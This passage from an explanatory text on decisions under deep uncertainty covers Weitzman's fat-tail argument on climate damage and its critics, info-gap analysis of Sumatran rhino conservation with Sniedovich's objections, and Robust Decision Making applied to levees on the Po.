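With a = 0.5, this simplifies to 2√B − 1. A floor of 1% of normal gives 2 × 10 − 1 = 19, and a floor of one millionth of normal gives 2 × 1,000 − 1 = 1,999.

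| Rate a | Floor at 1% | Floor at one millionth | No floor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 2 |
| 1.1 | 4.7 | 8.5 | 11 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 1,999 | Infinite |

In the bottom row, the answer depends on a floor that nobody can observe. The finite average in the middle row is not much safer to rely on, because a floor at 1% leaves out more than half of it.

A rate of 0.5 is extremely pessimistic, since it gives a 10% chance of consumption below 1% of normal. Suppose instead that only one future in 1,000 follows this distribution, and that disutility is 1 in all the others. The average disutility is then 1.02 with the higher floor and 3.0 with the lower one, so the unlikely catastrophe adds little to the average with the higher floor but triples it with the lower one.

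Computer simulations can easily miss the problem. With a = 0.5 and a floor at one millionth, half of the 1,999 comes from the worst 0.1% of outcomes, and a simulation with 100 random runs has a 90% chance of including none of them. Weitzman warned that standard simulations of climate policy had this weakness and said that modellers should oversample the worst cases.

A millionth of normal consumption would be about a cent a year for an average person, so people would die long before reaching it. Weitzman therefore tied the floor to the price people put on avoiding death. Studies of everyday risks suggest that this price, scaled up to a whole life, is about 100 times yearly consumption. If the price is λ times yearly consumption and η = 2, the floor is 1/(1 + λ) of normal consumption, or about 1% for λ = 100. For the end of civilisation, λ could be much higher. Ignoring discounting, the share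 of consumption worth paying to remove a catastrophe with probability q is qλ/(1 + qλ). With q at 0.5%, this is 33% for λ = 100, 83% for λ = 1,000 and 98% for λ = 10,000. People's choices about seat belts and dangerous jobs don't show which λ is right for a civilisation.

### Temperature and damage

*Climate sensitivity* is the eventual warming if the concentration of carbon dioxide doubles. Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, compared two distributions for it, a fat-tailed Pareto and a thin-tailed normal. Both have a median of 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. The chance of at least 6°C is 6% under the Pareto and 2% under the normal. For at least 10°C, it is 1.4% under the Pareto and 7 in 10 million under the normal.

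A fat tail for temperature adds little to the expected loss if the damage function gives small losses at high temperatures. In the 2008 version of DICE, warming of T degrees reduces output by aT²/(1 + aT²), with a = 0.002388, so warming of 10°C reduces output by 19%. If the economy grows by 2% a year for 200 years, that loss leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times. Weitzman found this hard to believe. At 11 to 12°C of warming, more than half of today's population would live in places where, at least once a year, the heat would kill a person after about six hours of exposure. Weitzman acknowledged that Nordhaus had never meant the function for such temperatures. In 2012 Weitzman proposed a steeper function, which gives similar losses at 3°C but reduces output by half at 6°C and by 99% at 12°C.

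The next table gives the average of 1/C for each combination of the two tails and two damage functions, assuming carbon dioxide doubles. The average would be 1 without climate damage. For simplicity, the calculation sets all sensitivities below the median to 3°C and omits growth and discounting.

| Damage function and floor | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| DICE, floor at 1% or 0.1% | 1.03 | 1.04 |
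| Steep, floor at 1% | 1.13 | 2.5 |
| Steep, floor at 0.1% | 1.13 | 6.3 |

An analyst who starts at the top left and changes one assumption at a time would conclude that the tail adds 0.01 and the damage function adds 0.10, but changing both together adds at least 1.4. The floor has no visible effect unless the tail is fat and the damage function is steep.

### The replies

Nordhaus replied in 2011 that the theorem holds only if the tail is fat, risk aversion is strong and losses are potentially unlimited. Dethier's *Methodologies of Uncertainty* recounts the exchange and later work on these conditions. Antony Millner, for instance, derived how the tail, damage and risk aversion together determine whether the average is finite. If the probability density of warming, T, falls as T^(−2) and damage grows as T², the average is finite only if risk aversion, η, is below 1.5.

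The small model supports Nordhaus on this point. If disutility is −ln C instead of 1/C, its average without a floor is 1/a, or 2 when a = 0.5. Bilal and Stock describe an influential climate model with logarithmic utility in which the social cost of carbon does not depend on uncertainty. That result comes from the choice of utility function, so it is not evidence that the uncertainty is harmless. Weitzman's price of a guaranteed extra unit would still be infinite, because the extra unit is worth 1/C under logarithmic utility.

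Nordhaus also objected that an infinite expected loss doesn't tell anyone what to do. An asteroid strike might have a very fat tail, but if nobody can prevent it, the tail is irrelevant to policy. Dethier adds that the basic model supports anything that raises future consumption as readily as it supports a carbon tax. This objection is sound against reading the theorem as a policy, but weaker against cutting emissions, which does change the tail. In Weitzman's fat-tailed case, holding greenhouse gases at the equivalent of 500 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide instead of 700 ppm lowers the chance of at least 10°C of warming from 3.2% to 0.8%.

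Robert Pindyck, an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in 2011 that an extra unit of consumption cannot have infinite value. If that value is limited, the expected loss is finite, and a thin tail can even justify more spending than a fat one. In Weitzman's figures for 700 ppm, warming of at least 5°C has a probability of 29% with the thin tail and 25% with the fat one, so the thin tail makes the stronger case for cutting emissions if all warming above 5°C is equally disastrous. The fat tail makes the stronger case if the disaster begins at 10°C, because warming of at least that much has a probability of 3.2% with the fat tail and 0.1% with the thin one. Pindyck is right that a limit removes the infinite loss, but the result still depends on where the limit is set.

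Others limit temperature instead, since physics presumably rules out warming of 50°C. With the steep damage function in the table above, capping warming at 12°C has the same effect as the 1% floor, and capping it at 17°C has the same effect as the 0.1% floor. The average is therefore 2.5 with the lower cap and 6.3 with the higher one, and no one has experienced warming in that range. With the DICE function, the average is 1.04 under both caps. A temperature limit determines the average only if damage rises slowly or scientists can locate the limit quite precisely.

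Very high warming would also arrive slowly. Weitzman accepted that 10°C would probably take several centuries, partly because the oceans have to warm first. Discounting disutility at 2% a year for 300 years divides it by about 380. This reduces the 19 in the small model to 0.05 and the 1,999 to 5.3, so whether the loss matters still depends on the floor. The delay also gives people time to learn and change course, but this helps less than it might because carbon dioxide stays in the air so long. If its concentration peaked at 800 ppm and all emissions then stopped, it would still be about 650 ppm a century later and 500 ppm after a thousand years.

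Later evidence has most strengthened the reply that climate sensitivity is better known than it was. Dethier notes that in 2021 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) put the top of its "very likely" range at 5°C, though with less confidence than it had in the bottom. If this means a 5% chance of exceeding 5°C, a Pareto tail with the same median puts the chance of exceeding 10°C at 0.2% instead of 1.4%. The averages for the steep function then fall from 2.5 to 1.3 and from 6.3 to 1.6, which weakens Weitzman's practical case considerably. Without a floor, though, the average would still be infinite, because the damage grows faster than the probabilities shrink.

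### Which possibilities should count

Weitzman came to regard infinity as a "side show". He thought the problem was that reasonable analysts could remove the infinity in different ways and get very different answers. He also argued that people who are unsure should lean towards the fat tail. If a policymaker gives each of the two tails a 50% chance, the average in the bottom row of the table is 3.7. This is more than three times the optimist's 1.13 but only about 40% below the pessimist's 6.3.

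This argument is valid for someone who maximises expected utility, but it applies to any sufficiently terrible scenario. Weitzman's other examples included pandemics, nuclear proliferation, asteroids, runaway computers and strangelets made in particle colliders. He worried more about climate change than about most of these because emissions are an unprecedented experiment, whereas astronomers can count asteroids. Nordhaus answered that money spent on preventing one catastrophe is not available for preventing the others.

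Dethier argues that Nordhaus and Weitzman disagreed less about evidence than about which possibilities a model should include. Both accepted that a collapse of civilisation was very unlikely and that nobody could say how unlikely. Nordhaus concluded that modellers should leave it out, work with their best estimates and revise them when surprises come. He thought panels of experts from different fields were better placed than individual modellers to judge the rest. Weitzman concluded that the model should include the collapse because its probability was uncertain. According to Dethier, rerunning the same economic models can't settle this, and a better test is whether the two approaches lead to different policies. The simpler model is preferable unless they do, in which case consistency requires treating other catastrophes the same way.

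Dethier is persuasive about the original dispute, but evidence can make the choice of tail assumption matter less. With the DICE damage function, including the fat tail changes the average loss by about 1%, so it hardly matters who is right. Research on how 5 or 6°C of warming would affect farming and health could therefore reduce the disagreement without settling how to treat unknown probabilities.

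Frank (2017), in *Ethics of the scientist qua policy advisor*, argues that an economist who leaves out the worst cases because their probabilities are imprecise has made an ethical choice about which error to risk, and has a professional duty not to present the result as neutral. Frank concedes that Weitzman's approach has an ethical problem too, because it requires someone to decide how much a civilisation is worth.

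### Sensitivity analysis when the variance is infinite

A Sobol index is a share of the total variance, so it is undefined when that variance is infinite. As the tail gets heavier, the variance becomes infinite before the average does. In the small model, the variance of disutility is finite only if a is above 2, so at a = 1.5 it is infinite, although the average is 3. The variance is also infinite when the DICE damage function is combined with Weitzman's fat tail, because it depends on the average of T⁴, which is infinite. Software will still print an index, since any finite sample has a finite variance, but the index will jump whenever a new extreme value enters the sample.

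Analysts can instead study the logarithm of the result, its median, or the chance that it passes a stated level. They can also set an explicit floor and vary it along with the other inputs. If the tail, the damage function and the floor (1% or 0.1%) each take two equally likely values, as in the table above, the first-order indices for the logarithm of the average disutility are 0.34 for the damage function, 0.26 for the tail and 0.04 for the floor. Interactions account for the remaining 0.36. An analyst who looked only at the first-order indices might decide to fix the floor, even though changing it multiplies the result by 2.5 in the worst combination.

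Simon Dietz, an economist at the London School of Economics, ran a fuller test in 2011 with PAGE, a climate–economy model that treats its uncertain inputs as random. He allowed losses of up to 99% of consumption and modeled two emissions paths under two sets of discounting assumptions. Frank reproduces the results, in 2008 dollars per ton of carbon dioxide.

| Emissions | Time preference and η | 5th percentile | Mean | 95th percentile |
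|---|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 0.1%, η = 1 | $21 | $445 | $1,862 |
| Business as usual | 1.5%, η = 3 | $5 | $346 | $1,359 |
| Stabilised at 550 ppm | 0.1%, η = 1 | $27 | $378 | $1,741 |
| Stabilised at 550 ppm | 1.5%, η = 3 | $4 | $224 | $335 |

The US government's 2010 estimate from the same model, for 550 ppm, was $43. The government used a higher discount rate, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but the gap is large. Weitzman had suggested that arguments about discounting might matter less than the tail. Dietz's results only partly support this, since changing the discounting assumptions lowers the mean by 22% on one path and 41% on the other. Dietz varied the uncertain inputs together and did not measure how much each contributed to the variation, so the table can't show which physical or economic input mattered most.

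Studies that change one assumption at a time also find large effects, especially from assumptions about damage. In one study described by Bilal and Stock, the social cost of carbon is $33 a ton if warming lowers the level of output, and $220 if it lowers the growth rate. In another, it is about $150 if economists estimate damage from local temperatures, and over $1,000 if they use global temperature, which also reflects storms and ocean warming. Cutting the discount rate from 3% to 2% has a smaller effect, raising the figure from $80 to $185 in a third study.

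More data of the same kind won't soon settle whether climate change affects the level of output or its growth rate. Economists have a few decades of records but need to estimate effects over centuries, much as Dutch engineers had a century of tide records but needed to estimate a 10,000-year flood. Bilal and Stock think the evidence favours lasting effects on the level of output, but they stress that this conclusion rests partly on theory and judgement.

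### Temperature limits and other ways round the average

A government can set a risk threshold instead of relying on the expected loss. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, countries agreed to hold warming well below 2°C and to try to limit it to 1.5°C. The agreement gives no probability of success, so scientists add one when they calculate how much more carbon dioxide the world can emit. Choosing that probability is as much a political decision as a scientific one. In 2021 the IPCC estimated that, from the start of 2020, the world could emit 1,350 billion tonnes for a 50% chance of staying below 2°C, 1,150 billion for a 67% chance and 900 billion for an 83% chance. Raising the required chance from 50% to 83% therefore cuts the budget by a third.

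A limit of this kind doesn't depend much on the tail, but it gives little protection against it. With either of Weitzman's distributions, a 50% chance of staying below 2°C requires a concentration of about 444 ppm. At that concentration, the chance of reaching 6°C is 1.9% with the fat tail and 1 in 59,000 with the thin one. A government could instead limit the chance of catastrophe directly, for example by allowing at most a 1% chance of reaching 10°C. The permitted concentration would then be about 520 ppm with the fat tail and 830 ppm with the thin one, so the policy would again depend on which tail is assumed.

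In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2026) recommends minimax regret. Climate scientists often average the forecasts of many models, sometimes with equal weights, but Manski sees no good reason for the weights. He, Alan Sanstad and Stephen DeCanio have proposed keeping the models separate and choosing the policy with the smallest maximum regret across them. They later did the same for a range of discount rates. Manski considers minimax regret less extreme than guarding only against the worst case.

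To illustrate the rule, suppose that holding concentrations at 700 ppm costs 1% of output, that 500 ppm costs 6%, and that Weitzman's steep damage function is right. The table shows each policy's cost plus the climate damage, as a share of output.

| Climate sensitivity | 700 ppm | 500 ppm |
|---|---|---|
| 2°C | 3.0% | 6.7% |
| 3°C | 9.5% | 7.7% |
| 6°C | 87% | 31% |

If planners consider only 2 and 3°C, the largest regret is 1.8 points for 700 ppm and 3.7 points for 500 ppm, so minimax regret selects 700 ppm. A worst-case rule would select 500 ppm, which supports Manski's claim that minimax regret is less conservative. If planners add 6°C, the largest regret for 700 ppm rises to 56 points and both rules select 500 ppm. Minimax regret doesn't require a probability for 6°C, but planners still have to decide whether to include it.

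The same question arises with the weighted average of best and worst cases that Farber favours, because officials first have to decide which cases are plausible enough to consider. In this example, if the worst case is a sensitivity of 6°C, 500 ppm is the better choice whenever the worst case gets a weight above 0.06. If the worst case is 3°C, the weight has to exceed 0.67. The decision therefore depends more on which worst case officials choose than on how pessimistic they are in weighting it.

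Manski's main criticism of the American debate is that neither side compares costs and benefits properly. A 2025 National Academies report defended the official finding that greenhouse gases endanger the public, which was the legal basis for federal climate rules until early 2026. It did not discuss the cost of cutting emissions. The same year, the Department of Energy commissioned a report from five sceptics, which mostly played down the damage. But Manski credits that report with seriously trying to say when strong action would be worthwhile. The report concluded that no emission controls are economically justified if climate sensitivity is below 2°C, and that immediate, aggressive controls become more imperative above 4.5°C.

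The same backward search can be applied to the climate example. With the steep damage function, 500 ppm becomes the better policy once climate sensitivity exceeds about 2.8°C, just below the usual best estimate of 3°C. With the DICE function, it becomes the better policy only above about 4.8°C, close to the top of the IPCC's range.

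## The Sumatran rhino: robustness measured outward from one estimate

In the climate example, the choice between two policies depended on one uncertain number, so it was enough to find the value at which the other policy became better. Conservation managers usually have to guess many numbers. *Info-gap decision theory*, which the Israeli engineer Yakov Ben-Haim set out in a 2001 book, extends the backward search to such cases. It starts from a best estimate of every number and measures how far all of them can be wrong before a plan stops being acceptable.

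### Three options and sixteen guesses

By the mid-1980s only a few small groups of Sumatran rhinos survived in South-East Asia, and logging and dams threatened their unprotected habitat. *Managing critically endangered species* (Maguire, Seal and Brussard, 1987) used decision analysis to compare ways of saving them. *Robust Decision-Making under Severe Uncertainty for Conservation Management* (Regan, Ben-Haim and colleagues, 2005) reworked a simplified version of that analysis with three options: moving rhinos to other sites, creating a new reserve, and breeding them in captivity. The outcome to avoid was the population's extinction within 30 years.

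The table gives their estimates of how likely each threat is to be the cause of decline and how likely the population is to survive 30 years under each option. "Demographic accidents" are runs of bad luck in a small population, such as several deaths in one year or a generation with too few females.

| Cause of decline | Probability | Moving rhinos | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
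| Poaching | 10% | 30% | 25% | 90% |
| Loss of habitat | 30% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| Demographic accidents | 50% | 5% | 9% | 1% |
| Disease | 10% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Overall chance of survival | | 9.5% | 14% | 19.5% |

Captive breeding ranks first on these figures, but all sixteen are guesses. Regan and colleagues based the probabilities on their reading of the literature and chose the survival chances for illustration. They also assumed that only one threat operates at a time, although they thought all four probably affect the rhino together.

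Captive breeding had also ranked first in the 1987 analysis, and conservationists tried it. It failed to increase the population, and capturing wild rhinos substantially harmed at least some of the groups they came from. Regan and colleagues listed several possible explanations: the numbers were wrong, the list of threats was incomplete, the threats overlapped or changed over time, or the numbers were right and the rhinos were unlucky. Their info-gap analysis addresses only the first of these.

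### How wrong the estimates can be

Let û stand for all the estimates together and u for the true values. The set U(α, û) contains every combination of values in which each value is within a fraction α of its estimate. With α = 0.2, for example, the 90% in the table could be anything from 72% to 100%. The four probabilities must still add up to 1. The sets are nested, so each one contains all the smaller ones, and α has no upper limit.

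The manager also chooses a minimum acceptable result, r\*. If r(d, u) is the result of option d when the true values are u, the robustness of the option is

α̂(d) = the largest α for which r(d, u) ≥ r\* for every u in U(α, û).

For the rhino, r(d, u) is the overall chance of survival. Its worst value within a set is easy to find. Every survival chance falls by the fraction α, and demographic accidents, against which all three options do worst, become as likely as the set allows. For captive breeding this gives

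(1 − α)[0.5(1 + α) × 0.01 + (1 − α) × 0.19] = (1 − α)(0.195 − 0.185α).

The same calculation gives (1 − α)(0.14 − 0.05α) for the new reserve and (1 − α)(0.095 − 0.045α) for moving rhinos. Setting each expression equal to the required chance of survival and solving for α gives that option's robustness.

| Required chance of survival | Moving rhinos | New reserve | Captive breeding |
|---|---|---|---|
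| 15% | Fails | Fails | 0.13 |
| 12% | Fails | 0.11 | 0.22 |
| 7% | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 5% | 0.36 | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| 3% | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.62 |

A manager who requires a 12% chance of survival should choose captive breeding, which meets the requirement even if every estimate is off by 22%, while one who would accept 5% should choose the reserve. Captive breeding has the highest estimated chance of survival because it protects well against poaching and disease. But it does almost nothing about demographic accidents, so if these are more likely than expected, its chance of survival falls more than the reserve's.

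The preferred option changes when the requirement is about 7% and α is about 0.41. Regan and colleagues' graph shows the change at about 0.15, which doesn't match the estimates and formulas they printed. The difference matters to a manager because such guesses are almost certain to be off by 15%. The case for captive breeding looks considerably stronger if the preference doesn't change until the error reaches 41%.

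*Why Risk Analysis is Difficult, and Some Thoughts on How to Proceed* (Ben-Haim, 2012) calls this kind of switch "preference reversal" and regards it as sensible, because the right choice depends on what the decision-maker needs. Choosing the option with the best predicted result relies on the model being right. If the requirement is the predicted 19.5%, captive breeding has no robustness, since the slightest unfavourable error makes it fail. Ben-Haim recommends *satisficing*, the economist Herbert Simon's term for aiming at a result that is good enough, and then choosing the option that reaches it under the largest errors.

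### A failure probability as the requirement

In engineering, the minimum acceptable result is often a risk threshold. Ben-Haim (2024), in *Probabilistic Reliability with Info-Gap Uncertainty*, describes a system with two units, each with an estimated failure probability of 1%. The estimated probability that both fail is 0.01%, the same as if the failures were independent. If the system needs both units, it fails with probability 0.01 + 0.01 − 0.0001 = 1.99%. If either unit is enough, it fails with probability 0.01%.

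Each of these probabilities may be wrong by up to h. If the system needs only one working unit and the limit on its failure probability is 1 in 1,000, the robustness is 0.001 − 0.0001 = 0.0009. The probability of a joint failure can then be up to ten times the estimate without breaching the limit. But the design breaches it if more than one in ten failures of one unit coincide with a failure of the other, which a shared fault could easily cause, as with the diesel generators in the nuclear example.

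If the system needs both units and the limit is 3%, the robustness is 0.005. This is more than five times the figure for the backup design, even though each unit's failure probability can rise to only one and a half times its estimate. The backup design is far more robust when measured as a multiple of the estimates, but far less robust in absolute terms.

Ben-Haim also lets the shape of a distribution vary. The estimate is a normal curve, and the true curve may differ from it by up to h times an "envelope" that, in the tails, falls as the inverse square of the distance from the mean. With h = 1, the probability of a result more than two standard deviations below the mean can rise from 2.3% to about 13%. The engineer doesn't have to say how likely such a fat tail is, but must choose the envelope. Ben-Haim suggests using engineering judgement and analogies with similar systems, which engineers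 also use to choose a tail when they have too little data.

### Sniedovich's objections

At the end of 2006, Moshe Sniedovich, an operations researcher at the University of Melbourne, began what he called a campaign to contain the spread of info-gap in Australia, where ecologists had started using it. In *Frequently Asked Questions about Info-Gap Decision Theory*, he calls info-gap a "voodoo decision theory". His tone made it easier for ecologists to dismiss him, but his two main objections are mathematical.

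Sniedovich (2010) shows in *A bird's view of info-gap decision theory* that Ben-Haim's measure is a case of the minimax rule, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s and which decision theorists call maximin when the outcomes are gains. In maximin form, each pair of α and u scores α if the result is acceptable and zero if it isn't. The robustness is the α whose lowest score over all u in U(α, û) is highest. Engineers and mathematicians had already used the same measure since about 1960 under the name "radius of stability".

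The more serious objection is that the measure is *local*, meaning it depends only on what happens near the estimate. Suppose the estimate is 1 and the true value could be anything from 0 to 100. Option A is acceptable from 0 to 2.5, and option B from 0 to 2 and from 3 to 100. Moving outward from 1, A first fails just beyond 2.5 and B just beyond 2, so A has a robustness of 1.5 and B of 1. Info-gap therefore ranks A higher, although B is acceptable over 99% of the range and A over only 2.5%.

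The two robustness figures would be the same even if the range extended to a million. In *Info-gap decision theory and the small applied world of environmental decision-making* (2008), Sniedovich calls this absurd for a theory meant to handle severe uncertainty. Ben-Haim recommended info-gap theory for use when the best models and data are highly uncertain, and accepted that the estimate might be badly wrong. Sniedovich compares the method to hunting for treasure around Brisbane when it could be anywhere in Australia. In *Fooled by Local Robustness* (2012), Sniedovich concludes that the measure is "utterly unsuitable" when the estimate is poor, the range is vast and nobody can say which values are more likely.

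Counting the acceptable share of the range also has weaknesses, because it treats all values as equally likely and depends on where the range ends. If the range stopped at 3 instead of 100, A would be acceptable over 83% of it and B over 67%. The example therefore shows that the two measures can disagree, but not that B is the safer choice.

### Replies from Ben-Haim and Burgman

Ben-Haim denies that info-gap is a worst-case method. In passages that Sniedovich reprinted in *Reviews of publications on Info-Gap decision theory* (2010), he says that nobody can know the worst case and that policy should not rest on guesses about it. An analyst using ordinary minimax has to fix the range of possibilities in advance, whereas one using info-gap fixes the required result and calculates the range. The rhino table shows why this practical difference can be useful, but it doesn't refute Sniedovich's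 proof, because the calculation still finds the worst case within each set.

Ben-Haim defends looking only near the estimate by arguing that a robust choice is often a good bet even if nobody knows the probabilities. He cites formal results for a wide range of applications, and evidence that info-gap strategies are widespread among foraging animals and in financial markets, where competition would eliminate anyone who made bad bets. His argument may hold where the estimate is informative. In *The CSIRO Report (Keith Hayes, 2011)*, which discusses an assessment by an Australian government scientist, Sniedovich replies that looking only near the estimate makes sense only if the true value is more likely to be there. Info-gap is supposed to avoid such assumptions.

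Mark Burgman, an ecologist and co-author of the rhino study, defended the method in 2008 on more practical grounds. He argued that a manager eventually has to buy the reserve or build the fence and, after making a tentative choice, wants to know how wrong its assumptions can be before the outcome becomes unacceptable. He added that no method can guarantee that the true value lies in the safe region. Sniedovich answered that the estimate is just as poor after the choice as before it, and that ecologists had presented info-gap as a way to find robust decisions under severe uncertainty, not as a check on decisions already made. Sniedovich is right about the rhino study, which used info-gap to rank the options and has "severe uncertainty" in its title.

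### What other ecologists concluded

Two of the most useful assessments come from ecologists who had published an info-gap paper with Ben-Haim in 2007. In a 2013 review, Keith Hayes and three colleagues warn against using info-gap as a default for severe uncertainty, in passages that Sniedovich quotes. They were concerned that the method is local, its results are sensitive to the initial estimates, analysts choose the error model arbitrarily, and some analysts bring in ideas of plausibility that the theory excludes.

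McCarthy (2014), in *Contending with uncertainty in conservation management decisions*, now agrees with critics that info-gap can handle less uncertainty than claimed. Burgman and Helen Regan had argued that analysts often cannot guess a probability distribution reliably, and would do better to ask how large the errors can grow before the ranking of options changes. McCarthy replies that analysts then have to guess an initial value and a model of the errors around it, which are broadly equivalent to a median and a distribution. In his example, a manager decides how long to search a site for an invasive plant. The most robust search time changes substantially with the starting estimates, and depends on whether the upper limits grow by a fixed amount or by a multiple.

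The rhino ranking also depends on the error model. Suppose each survival chance can be wrong by the same number of percentage points, instead of by the same fraction, but cannot fall below zero. The probabilities of the four threats vary as before, so α = 0.1 means an error of ten points in each survival chance and 10% in each threat's probability. Captive breeding is then more robust than the reserve at every requirement, so the preference never reverses. Under the original model, α = 0.1 lowers the 90% chance of surviving poaching under captive breeding by nine points, but lowers the reserve's 25% chance by only 2.5 points. The study's data don't show which error model is better.

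McCarthy also describes a decision that is insensitive to the probabilities. Suppose the manager can accept at most six hours' work in total. Removing the plant takes three hours if the search finds it, but removing it later takes ten if the search misses it. The best way to stay within six hours is to search for three and keep three for removal. This holds whatever the chance that the plant is there, and however quickly searching finds it, as long as more searching makes a miss less likely. The result follows from the hours involved, so the manager doesn't need a starting estimate of the probabilities from which to measure robustness.

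The method is still in use despite the criticism. In *Managing Uncertainty in Decision Making for Conservation Biology*, Ben-Haim (2023) again presents it as a way to manage deep uncertainty. The Technion website that includes the *Biological Conservation* page also has sections on the method's use in engineering, medicine, economics and national security. McCarthy still considers it helpful for studying variation around an estimate, but he objects to the larger claim.

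### When a local test is enough

The example with options A and B can show how good an estimate has to be. A fails if the true value is above 2.5, and B fails if it is between 2 and 3. So A is safer only if the true value is more likely to be between 2 and 2.5 than above 3. Suppose uncertainty about the value is lognormal, as in the nuclear example, with a median equal to the estimate of 1 and an error factor of 2 or 10.

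| Uncertainty about the true value | Chance that A fails | Chance that B fails |
|---|---|---|
| Lognormal, error factor 2 | 1.5% | 4.5% |
| Lognormal, error factor 10 | 26% | 9% |
| All values from 0 to 100 equally likely | 97.5% | 1% |

The two options are equally safe at an error factor of about 3.3. Info-gap favors the safer option below that factor and the less safe one above it. Counting the acceptable share of the range favors the less safe option when the error factor is below 3.3. The local test is informative when large errors are unlikely, but it can't show whether they are. An analyst needs other evidence for that, such as how accurate similar estimates have proved.

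If the other fifteen estimates are right, captive breeding has a better overall chance than the reserve as long as it gives the population more than a 35% chance of surviving poaching. The table's estimate is 90%, far above 35%. But by 2005 it was clear that the captures had harmed some wild groups and that captive breeding had failed to increase the population, so a true figure below 35% was plausible.

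## Levees on the Po: a robust choice that changes with the assumed distribution

The info-gap analysis of the rhino started from one estimate of each number and then considered values further and further from it. RAND's Robust Decision Making (RDM), which Robert Lempert and colleagues developed around 2000, starts from the whole range of values that each number might take. It doesn't need a best estimate, so a bad one can't mislead the analyst. Lempert (2019), in *Robust Decision Making (RDM)*, describes the aim as making better decisions rather than better predictions.

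### How the method works

An RDM study has four steps, and analysts usually go through them more than once.

1. List the uncertain factors, the options, the measures of success, and a model that connects them.
2. Generate thousands of scenarios, each with one value for every uncertain factor, and run every option through them.
3. Set a minimum acceptable result and search for the conditions in which an option fails to reach it. This step is called "scenario discovery".
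4. Change the options to deal with those failures, run them again, and prefer the option that succeeds in the most scenarios.

Because there are no agreed probabilities, analysts usually draw each factor independently and uniformly from the widest range they consider physically plausible. They assume that this favours no outcome, so the choice of sampling method won't affect which option proves robust. This assumption is called *scenario neutrality*.

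Ranking options by the share of scenarios in which they succeed still treats all the sampled values as equally likely. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, raise this implicit distribution as a philosophical problem for RDM, since analysts use the method when nobody can agree on a distribution. They think the method's defenders may have an answer. The implicit distribution matters in practice if a different one would change the choice, and a study of the Po in Italy tested whether it would.

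### Where the levees might break

Levees line the lower Po for about 115 km from Borgoforte to Pontelagoscuro and protect 17 low-lying areas against a flood with a yearly probability of 0.5%. In *Belief-Informed Robust Decision Making (BIRDM)*, Ciullo, Domeneghetti and colleagues (2022) asked how to limit the damage from a rarer flood, with a yearly probability of 0.2%.

The damage depends on where the levees break. Engineers describe the strength of a levee with a *fragility curve*, which gives the probability that it will breach if the water reaches a given level. Drawing one requires detailed knowledge of the soil, and even a good curve can leave out a cause of failure. In January 2014 a levee on the Secchia, a tributary of the Po, failed during a minor flood because animals had burrowed into it.

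Ciullo and colleagues therefore treated the breach level as deeply uncertain. They divided the levees into 52 stretches and let each one breach at any level from its crest to 2 m below, with all levels equally likely. They gave ordinary distributions to the other uncertain factors, such as the flood's duration, the flow in the tributaries and the damage a given depth of water does to houses. They then ran the model 4,500 times with the existing levees.

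Five of the areas flooded, all upstream. Breaches there let out water that would otherwise have threatened the areas downstream. For each area, Ciullo and colleagues set the limit of acceptable damage at the level exceeded in the worst quarter of these runs, so doing nothing stays within the limit about 75% of the time.

Ciullo and colleagues then used scenario discovery to search 59 variables for the conditions behind the worst losses. In the area with the most damage, these were a large flood volume, houses that were easily damaged, and breaches at low water in two stretches. They chose seven stretches to improve, based on results like these and the layout of the levees. The options were to raise the levees there by up to a metre or to strengthen them so that water could pour over the top without causing a breach.

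The table shows how often each option kept the damage within the limit under uniform sampling. The last column shows the results when Ciullo and colleagues used 15 other distributions instead. The areas are named after the rivers around them.

| Area | Strengthen | Raise | Do nothing | Best option under the 15 alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crostolo–Secchia B | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.74 | Strengthen, in all 15 |
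| Oglio–Mincio B | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.75 | Raise, in all 15 |
| Crostolo–Secchia C | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.74 | Raise, in all 15 |
| Oglio–Mincio C | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.74 | Raise if levees are weak, otherwise do nothing |
| Secchia–Panaro A | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.74 | Raise if levees are weak, otherwise do nothing |

### Reweighting the same runs

The obvious way to test a different distribution is to run the model again, but Ciullo and colleagues used a method from 1987 that needs no new runs. Let h be the density from which the analyst drew the scenarios and f the density that someone believes is right. Each run i, with inputs xᵢ and damage yᵢ, gets a weight wᵢ, and the probability of exceeding the damage limit y\* becomes

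P(y > y\*) = (1/n) Σ wᵢ · 1[yᵢ > y\*], with wᵢ = f(xᵢ)/h(xᵢ).

The term 1[yᵢ > y\*] is 1 if the run exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise. Runs that the new belief makes more likely get more weight, and the others get less.

The 15 alternative fragility curves are normal distributions with a standard deviation of 0.3 m. Their means run from 0.6 m below the crest (the strongest levee) to 1.3 m below it (the weakest), in steps of 5 cm. Each breach is weighted by its density under the curve divided by the uniform density, which is 0.5 per metre. Under the middle curve, a breach at the mean of 0.95 m below the crest has a density of 1.33 per metre and gets a weight of 2.66. A breach 60 cm lower gets a weight of 0.36.

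An invented example shows how this can reverse a ranking. With the success rates below, strengthening succeeds 81% of the time and raising 75% under uniform sampling, as in Oglio–Mincio B.

| Breach level below the crest | Strengthen | Raise | Weight under the middle curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.5 m | 95% | 75% | 0.27 |
| 0.5 to 1.0 m | 70% | 80% | 2.00 |
| 1.0 to 1.5 m | 65% | 75% | 1.60 |
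| 1.5 to 2.0 m | 95% | 70% | 0.13 |

With the weights, strengthening succeeds 70.5% of the time and raising succeeds 77.3% of the time. Strengthening led under uniform sampling because it did very well on the strongest and weakest levees, which are unlikely under the middle curve.

In the real Oglio–Mincio B, strengthening ranked first under uniform sampling but under none of the 15 curves, so its lead must similarly have come from scenarios to which the curves give little weight. Uniform sampling puts 35% of breach levels either within 30 cm of the crest or more than 1.6 m below it, while an equal mixture of the 15 curves puts only about 8% there. If an engineer is confident that breaches occur mostly in the middle of the range, the uniform result is the wrong one to use.

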